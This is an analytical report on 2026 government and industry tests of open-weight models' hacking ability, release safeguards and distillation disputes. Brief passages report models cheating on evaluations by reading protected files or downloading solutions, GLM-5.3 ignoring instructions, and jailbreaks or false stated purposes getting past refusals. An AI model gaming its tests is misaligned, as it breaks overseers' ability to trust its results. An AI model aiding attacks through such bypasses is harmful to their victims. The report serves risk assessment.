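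GLM-5.2 kept up with the two closed models at all four levels of difficulty, so it didn't match their average by doing better on easy tasks and worse on the hard ones, which matter more to an attacker. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, though, so the comparison there is rough.

Some of the successes may also have come from cheating. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.2 cheated more in training than GLM-5.1 had, for example by reading protected evaluation files or downloading reference solutions, and that the company had to build a guard against this. Closed models also cheated in AISI's hacking tests, and no published figures show whether open or closed models gained more from cheating.

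AISI saw closed models improve quickly up to February 2026, and GLM-5.2 still caught up with that month's best within four months, so the lag did not shrink because of a slowdown in closed models. How much it shrank is less certain than the new figures, since AISI has not named the open-weight models behind the old range or published their scores.

Neither GLM-5.2 nor V4-Pro matched Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the closed models that arrived in April. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. AISI did not make this forecast, and warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump.

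### Nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones

Each short task tests one skill, while The Last Ones requires a model to combine many skills in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with four subnets, or separate sections. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and averaged how far it got.

On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11. It stalled there, about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had got, which Anthropic had released just under seven months before GLM-5.2. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in AISI's spring tests.

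AISI's other ranges gave broadly similar results. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few of them and one awkward step can hold a model back for a whole run.

### Why GLM-5.2 stalled

AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was unable to sustain a long plan. Opus 4.6 got about five steps further into the network even though GLM-5.2 matched it on the short tasks, which favours the second explanation. But 70 tasks can't cover every technique, and step 12 may need one that GLM-5.2 had not learned.

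Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) provides stronger evidence. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines through three sets of tests. The first contained self-contained technical tasks. GLM-5.2 solved three that required several stages of exploitation, low-level debugging and a change of approach when its first idea failed. The second set, CyScenarioBench, contained multi-stage attacks, and GLM-5.2 completed none of them. It often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to build on that progress. The third set required original vulnerability research on real targets. GLM-5.2 solved none of these tasks, although it wrote its own tools and investigated some odd behaviour in the targets.

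Irregular found GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable. All three closed models did better on attacks with many stages. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2 had comparable technical depth and fell short mainly in sustaining a long chain of dependent steps. In some of the tasks it failed, GLM-5.2 had already got code running on the target or gained access to an internal network, which is hard to do without security skill. Irregular's public summary gives no scores for the closed models, so readers can't judge how much better they did.

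GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test that involves no hacking and asks a model to rewrite a whole program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% in CAISI's tests, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60%. That gap is much wider than the one between the two models on hacking puzzles, and rewriting a program is a long job in which early mistakes cause trouble later. However, PortBench is a poor guide to how far a model can get through a network, because V4-Pro scored 44% on it but got less far than GLM-5.2 in The Last Ones.

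An evaluator could separate the two explanations by starting GLM-5.2 at step 12 with all the information it should have found in the first 11 steps. If it then made further progress, it had the necessary skill but had failed to keep track of its earlier findings.

The cause of the longer lag on ranges matters to defenders because an attacker can make up for a model's poor planning by dividing an attack into short tasks and steering the model from one to the next. If poor planning is the cause, the four-month lag on short tasks would be a better guide to the danger than the seven-month lag on ranges. Steering would help much less if the model didn't know a technique. Attackers who want a model to work unsupervised against many targets at once can't steer each attack, so the longer lag is more relevant for them whatever its cause.

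### CAISI's estimate

CAISI completed its own assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July. It fitted a separate scale for hacking, based on the benchmarks Cybench, CVE-Bench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 came out level with Opus 4.6, as it had on AISI's short tasks.

GLM-5.2 was probably slightly worse than Opus 4.6 on the puzzles, rather than level with it. It solved 39.3% of CTF-Archive-Diamond, with a standard error of 2.9 points, while Opus 4.6 had solved 46% in CAISI's earlier tests. If the standard error for Opus 4.6 is about the same, the gap is roughly one and a half times the standard error of the difference. GLM-5.2 was far behind GPT-5.5, which had solved 71%.

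The table shows which closed models GLM-5.2 matched in each comparison.

| Comparison | Closed models GLM-5.2 matched | Their release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking scale | Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 months |

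In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed by less in hacking than in general ability. By contrast, Chinese models in 2025 were furthest behind in hacking, and V4-Pro's widest gap with GPT-5.5 was also in hacking. Because of the jump in April, GLM-5.2 could be only four months behind and still trail GPT-5.5 by 31 points.

CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2's weights because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. It checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test, but it could not do the same for hacking because Z.ai had published no hacking scores.

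Z.ai published coding scores and described GLM-5.2 as falling roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### What GLM-5.2 refused to do

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests for help with hacking that CAISI gave it, each of which had a clearly criminal or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed. In 2025, by contrast, DeepSeek's R1-0528 had responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI added a jailbreak. CAISI also tried 31 public hijacking attacks on agents running GLM-5.2, and none worked.

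CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks, each allowing up to 300 turns to develop an exploit. None of the tasks mentioned a crime, and GLM-5.2 never refused. Its refusals evidently depended much more on the stated purpose than on the work itself. A criminal can leave out the purpose or invent a respectable one. Posts on criminal forums described in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* suggest that some had already discovered this, and that just claiming to be protecting one's own company could be enough to get the model's help.

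GLM-5.2 was just as willing in tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks. It refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not complete that benchmark with it. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in hacking and biology, which agrees with the government estimates. But the comparison with Opus 4.7 is weak evidence about the lag, because SaferAI did not have a full set of hacking results for that model.

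SaferAI's difficulty shows a limit of the other comparisons. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their developers' outer safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, switched off. This is the right way to measure what the models can do, but the public can't use them in that form. An attacker who can't get past the filters may find GLM-5.2 more useful than a stronger closed model that keeps refusing. Some attackers will get past the filters. The Next Web also reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The developers of those models can at least block a jailbreak once they know about it.

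Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks developers should not publish models with dangerous abilities. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, disagrees. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, and Delangue argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos replies that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can. The two positions are partly compatible, because a capable model that doesn't refuse to analyse an attack helps a defender, but only one with the staff to use it, which many of the most likely victims lack.

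### What an attack costs

Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a range run of 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI used other companies to host the open-weight models, so its actual bills may have differed.

For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 71 runs with V4-Pro. Extra runs help little if a model gets stuck in the same place every time instead of failing in different ways. On average, V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

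AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved at every attempt.

| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open-weight model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 was 46% cheaper than Opus 4.6 for a run of fixed length but 60% cheaper per solved task, so it must have used fewer tokens, or fewer of the expensive kind. V4-Pro cost 1.4% as much as Opus 4.5 for a run of fixed length but 2.2% as much per solved task, which suggests that it needed more tokens to do the same work. These figures come from tasks that neither model ever failed, and the advantage would shrink on harder ones if the cheaper model needed more attempts.

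### Do standard setups underrate open-weight models?

Government evaluators use plain scaffolds, which could account for some of the measured lag if open-weight models need more help from a scaffold than closed models do to perform at their best. AISI thinks its untuned setup probably reduced the measured performance of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro slightly.

A larger token budget didn't change the result on short tasks. AISI repeated its comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, 20 times the original limit, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

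CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which only specifies the format of the answer. A similar prompt might raise its hacking scores, but nobody had published one.

Scaffolds designed for security work can do much more. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) describes a system in which several specialised agents divide the work of analysing code, building an exploit and checking it. Using GLM-5.2, the system reproduced 1,278 of CyberGym's 1,507 known vulnerabilities (84.8%) on the first attempt. It had reproduced 84.0% with the older GLM-5.1, so changing the model gained only about 12 tasks. This is good evidence that an open-weight model can reach a high score in the right system, but Tencent did not report scores for GLM-5.2 without the system or for a closed model with it.

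Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in code, ran the most widely noticed practitioner test. It asked models to search real open-source applications for one kind of flaw, where a program shows a record to anyone who supplies its number without checking whether they are allowed to see it. Such flaws are hard to spot because they consist of a missing check rather than dangerous code.

Semgrep scored the models with a measure called F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of reported flaws that are real, with recall $R$, the share of real flaws that the model reports:

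$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a program has 20 such flaws and a model reports ten, of which seven are real, the model's precision is 70%, its recall is 35%, and its F1 is about 47%. A model can't get a high F1 by reporting every possible flaw or only the most likely one.

| Model | Scaffold | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | Semgrep's own | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | Semgrep's own | 53% |
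| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Simple | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | Claude Code | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.8/4.7 (closed) | Claude Code | 28% |
| MiniMax M3 (open-weight) | Simple | 23% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code (open-weight) | Simple | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | Probably OpenAI's Codex | 20% |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B (open-weight) | Simple | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 (open-weight) | Simple | 17% |

GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's models, which ran in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and it cost about $0.17 for each real flaw it found. But Semgrep cautions that this was one task, one set of programs and one run. The two-point lead over Opus 4.6 could easily disappear in a second run. The models had the same prompt but different scaffolds, so Claude Code may have lowered the scores of Anthropic's models. Finding a flaw in source code is also only the first part of an attack.

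Semgrep's results weaken the case that plain setups are unfair to open-weight models in particular. Semgrep's own scaffold lists the places where a program receives requests and points the model at them. GPT-5.5 scored three times as high with the scaffold as without it, and Opus 4.8 with the scaffold scored nearly twice as high as the Claude Code entry. Closed models, too, can do much more than plain setups show. Semgrep didn't test GLM-5.2 in the same scaffold, so these results can't show whether open-weight or closed models gain more from it.

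The software company Graphistry tested GLM-5.2 on security investigations and, according to Axios, found it on a par with leading American models. It was the first open-weight model that Graphistry would recommend for work that needs nearly the quality of the best closed models. Graphistry also suspected that Z.ai had distilled it from closed models. Investigating an attack takes some of the same knowledge as carrying one out, but a model can investigate attacks well without being able to break into anything. Neither company's result contradicts AISI's or CAISI's, since both institutes also found GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6 on work that doesn't require a long chain of actions.

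Defenders who go by the score of the best single open-weight model may underestimate an attacker who uses several. Lebovic (2026), in *deepseek v4 thinks different*, ran open-weight models on ten penetration-testing scenarios, with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. On its own, V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.1, but it approached the targets differently, and the two together found and exploited more vulnerabilities than either did alone. An attacker with both sets of weights could use them this way at little extra cost. Pairs of closed models might gain just as much.

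## July and August 2026: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the writing of exploits

GLM-5.2 had matched February's best closed models on short hacking tasks. Turning a flaw in well-protected software into control of a machine is harder than most of those tasks, and the best closed models were far ahead at it. Two Chinese open-weight models narrowed the gap in the summer of 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it completed no exploits in a joint British and American test. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and reported that it scored 22 percentage points higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark, ExploitBench.

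### How ExploitBench grades an exploit

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object that tests such as CyberGym leave out the hard part of an attack because they count a crash as success. Their benchmark uses 41 flaws, all reported in 2024 or later, in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. V8 is a difficult target with several layers of protection. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher to submit a working exploit for one of these flaws against the deployed version.

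All the flaws have published fixes. The model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description and the fix, which shows where the mistake was. It doesn't receive an example of an attack. It then has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool call.

Lee and Brumley divide progress into 16 milestones on five levels. At the first level, the model's input only has to reach the faulty code. At the second, it has to trigger the flaw, typically causing a crash. The third requires some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, an enclosed area meant to contain damage, and the fourth requires control over memory outside it. At the fifth, the model takes over the program's execution and finally runs its own code (arbitrary code execution).

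Epoch AI describes the score as the average share of milestones reached. If a model reaches $n_j$ milestones on flaw $j$, its score is

$$S = \frac{1}{41}\sum_{j=1}^{41}\frac{n_j}{16}$$

The two lowest levels contain five of the 16 milestones, so a model that triggered every flaw and never got further could score 31%. If it also gained full control inside the sandbox every time but never escaped, it could score 56%. A model could therefore score 50% without finishing a single exploit.

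The grading program sets new random values each time it runs a submission, and gives credit only if the submission works in three rounds. In the first tests, 429 submissions contained a fixed memory address that the model had found or guessed, and none of them earned credit. The random values also make it harder for a model to succeed by reciting a published exploit, although it can still use techniques it has read about.

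The table covers some of the models that Lee and Brumley tested in spring 2026. For each level, it shows the number of flaws on which a model reached at least one milestone of that level across three attempts.

| Model | Triggering the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside it | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
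| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Almost no model the public could use, open or closed, got past the sandbox. The open-weight models mostly got stuck a level earlier, able to trigger a flaw but not exploit it. A larger budget would probably have made little difference, because the number of turns the models had left when they got stuck varied widely.

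Lee and Brumley point out that an attacker with a finished exploit from this test would still have to make it work on software versions and machines that differ from the test system, and get past tools that look for intrusions.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch, before Moonshot released the weights. According to NIST, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, a difference of just over one milestone per flaw. Kimi K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

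Kimi K3 did comparatively better on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anything from under 1% to about 45%. Four publicly available closed models had already completed the attack, the two most reliable in six and seven of ten attempts.

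The estimate of the lag depends on whether it is based on first completions or average steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April, and Kimi K3 did so a little over three months later. But Kimi K3's average was closer to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then five months old, than to Mythos Preview's 22. The average gives the sounder estimate because it uses all ten attempts, though a single completion still matters to a defender because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

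AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3, like Mythos Preview in the spring, could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own. The test range still had no active defenders. TechInformed adds that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 of 32 has done less than half the work of the full attack.

AISI and CAISI ran only selected evaluations of Kimi K3 because of the way Moonshot hosted it, and they called the results preliminary. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings were based on several benchmarks. If Kimi K3 was better at other kinds of hacking than at writing exploits, its rating was too low. The results also left out AISI's short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 had trailed by four months. AISI intended to give Kimi K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2 once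 the weights were public.

As in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, the closed models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training. Z.ai kept its existing method but applied it to a larger and more varied set of environments, which are simulated workspaces where the model attempts a task and earns a reward for the result.

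*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai trained the model. Z.ai needed more training environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and marked the model's attempts. Z.ai trusted a marker's verdict only if the marker had accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Unlike DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm, which compares a group of attempts at the same question, Z.ai's method learns from attempts one at a time, so it doesn't have to wait for a whole batch to finish. Z.ai also divided the records of long attempts into condensed segments so that the model could learn from them. That may have helped with hacking in particular, since GLM-5.2 had been weakest at long chains of dependent steps.

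Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's hacking skill "emergent" and says that it grew faster than expected. The word can mislead, because according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. KrASIA puts more weight on the general training in software development and notes that Z.ai did not build a dedicated security model. Both accounts could be right, since Z.ai may have trained the model to find flaws and been surprised by how much it learned about exploiting them. The company has not disclosed the training data that would settle this.

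GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, which was announced two months earlier. The average rose from about four milestones per flaw to nearly nine. This gain came from one round of post-training, in the skill where open-weight models trailed most.

The result also limits how far anyone can trust a test of an open-weight model at its release, because the test does not show how much further training could improve the model. When OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking in 2025, training on 264 puzzles brought almost no gain. Z.ai had a model more than six times as large and a far more ambitious training programme. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had a model that could learn to write exploits much better than it did in the July evaluations, though few people have the means to train it that way.

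### First at triggering flaws, behind at exploiting them

The table shows the results Z.ai published for GLM-5.3, its predecessor and two leading closed models. A third benchmark, ExploitGym, has 869 tasks in Z.ai's version, and its columns give the number solved within two hours and within six hours. Z.ai's model card labels the Anthropic model Fable 5, but some coverage of the launch attributes the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores to Mythos 5.

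| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 | 130 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 | 39 |
| Fable 5 (closed) | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 | 293 |

*GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by the small software company noze, points out that CyberGym only requires a model to trigger known vulnerabilities, though Axios describes it as a test of finding them. A model can get full marks on CyberGym without going beyond the second of ExploitBench's five levels. GLM-5.3 could therefore come first on CyberGym while trailing by more than 20 points on ExploitBench.

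GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym was also too small to show that it was better than the two closed models. It led them by 0.7 and 0.9 points, and the standard error is about 0.9 points for a score near 84% on 1,507 tasks. All eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77% and 85%, so CyberGym no longer separates strong models well. Tencent had already reached 84.8% with GLM-5.2 by running it in a specialised scaffold.

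A CyberGym score also depends on how much information the model is given at the start. The benchmark has four levels of information, and noze cites an older test in which the same agent succeeded 3.45% of the time with the least information and 17.12% with the most. Z.ai doesn't say in its test notes which level it used.

*ExploitGym* (2026) gives credit only for finished exploits. Its targets are ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. In the tests on ordinary programs, the model has to retrieve a secret string that it can read only by running its own code inside the target. GLM-5.3 solved 12% of the tasks in two hours, up from 3% for GLM-5.2, which shows that the gain in writing exploits went beyond partial progress on V8. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 25%. When the limit rose to six hours, GLM-5.3 solved another 25 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol another 77. A test with only a short time limit would therefore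 have understated the gap between them, much as small token budgets do.

The 54.4% may partly reflect the scaffold, since Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, while Lee and Brumley's main results come from a plain scaffold. In their tests, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 13 flaws with the plain scaffold and on 20 with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Z.ai describes an ExploitBench setup only for GLM-5.3, and its figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match, after rounding, those AISI and CAISI had published. Z.ai may have copied those figures, in which case the models were not tested under the same conditions. Even so, a better scaffold is unlikely to explain a gain of almost five milestones per flaw.

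Z.ai could also have trained on the benchmark. ExploitBench's code and test systems are public, and its grading is meant to be reliable enough for reinforcement learning. There's no evidence that Z.ai did this, and the improvement on ExploitGym, where only a minority of the tasks involve V8, suggests that the skill is more general.

### What independent testers found

No one outside Z.ai had confirmed the CyberGym score when the company announced it. GLM-5.3 was missing from the benchmark's public leaderboard on 18 August, according to noze.

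Outside tests support the larger claim that GLM-5.3 writes exploits much better than its predecessor. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the British AISI, published an evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as the previous model at developing exploits, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

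Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They also cite CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which rated it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Abdullahi (2026) summarises Anthropic's comparison in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its policy of restricted access was wise. But its finding fits the ExploitBench scores from CAISI's tests, in which Mythos Preview scored 57%. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the lag on this skill was a little under five months. The finding is also the first sign that an open-weight model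 had nearly caught up with the jump that closed models made in April.

GLM-5.3 was less impressive at long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, and GLM-5.2 had completed none of the multi-stage attacks in an earlier Irregular evaluation. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, and Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it got some of its correct answers by cheating. This is a reason to trust benchmarks like ExploitBench more, since its graders check that the model really has the control it needs.

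### What a two-week delay can achieve

Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its own service from the day of the announcement but held back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. During that time it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen list the safeguards as screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people used or changed the model once it released the weights.

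Of those three safeguards, only the refusal training comes with the weights, and it was not strong. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. More time might have produced better refusals, but fine-tuning would still remove them.

A delay can do more good if defenders use it to find and fix flaws. On 18 August, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, nearly 1,100 of them serious or critical. Outside security teams had submitted most of them. Only 53 had been made public. The other 98% were under embargo, which usually means that a fix isn't ready or widely installed. The weights were due on 28 August. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted for much longer, and its partners used it to find more than 10,000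 vulnerabilities in important software.

Z.ai argues that strong defensive tools should be available to maintainers of open-source software and small security teams, not only to partners chosen by a few closed developers. This is a good reason to widen access, but Z.ai could do much of that through its own service, except for users whose code can't leave their premises. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing closed model, but the warning applies to any developer's weights.

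Z.ai also fixed the length of the delay in advance, so the tests had little chance of changing the decision. The partners' findings would have had more influence if the delay had ended only when the model passed a stated test or when maintainers had repaired the worst flaws.

Delaying a model's release does not help with software flaws that are discovered after it. ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn a published fix into an attack, and developers publish new fixes constantly. An attacker with GLM-5.3 can see from each fix where the mistake was, and organisations that take weeks to install the fix are exposed until they do. Hugging Face has since counted more than 410,000 downloads of the model in a single month.

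## February to November 2026: how much of the catching up is copying

Models like Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by months rather than years. American companies and officials said this was because the developers had trained them on the closed models' answers. There is good evidence that Chinese developers did this on a large scale, but it is much less clear how much of their models' ability, especially their ability to hack, came from it.

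### The accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers went through resellers, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Lawfare reports that OpenAI and Google also complained of distillation attacks that month.

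In June Anthropic described a larger campaign in a letter to American senators and White House officials, and blamed it on operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The table shows the four campaigns as Anthropic described them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted |
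|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking other answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks as an agent |

*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Alibaba campaign ran between 22 April and 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might make. Anthropic says it recognises such campaigns by the pattern of hundreds of accounts sending variations of one request about the same narrow skill.

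In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using a covert platform to distill Anthropic's Fable model for Kimi K3 and of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's models.

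On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, Moonshot allegedly used 18 American models, and Z.ai allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In June, the security company Graphistry had suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of the same two models. Axios reported the suggestion but gave no evidence for it.

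Some of the advisory's claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the advisory as saying that DeepSeek's campaign drew on Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, among others, and was used to train R1 and V3. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a month after R1, and GPT-5 more than six months after, so their outputs could have been used to train later DeepSeek models but not the original R1.

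Sources also disagree about Kimi K3. According to Kratsios and the advisory, Moonshot trained it on Fable 5, while Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. A short interval doesn't rule out an effect, because developers can start using a new model quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

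### The replies

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The agencies said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, and SecureWorld notes that they gave no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

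China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected the accusation against Moonshot in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the claims lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one American company, Thinking Machines, had used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5's weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

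In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Government documents encouraged distillation in general but did not tell companies to distill American models.

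At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the official offered a measurement of its contribution.

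### What a paid interface gives away

In the original form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, a model gives every possible next token a probability. If $q(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ and $p(v)$ is the student's, training reduces

$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v)$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose the teacher gives one command 60%, a second 30% and a third 10%. The student learns about all three. Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that closed models don't give customers the information this requires. A customer sees only the command the teacher chose, $y$, and can only train the student to reduce $-\log p(y)$. It takes many answers to recover what the probabilities would have shown directly.

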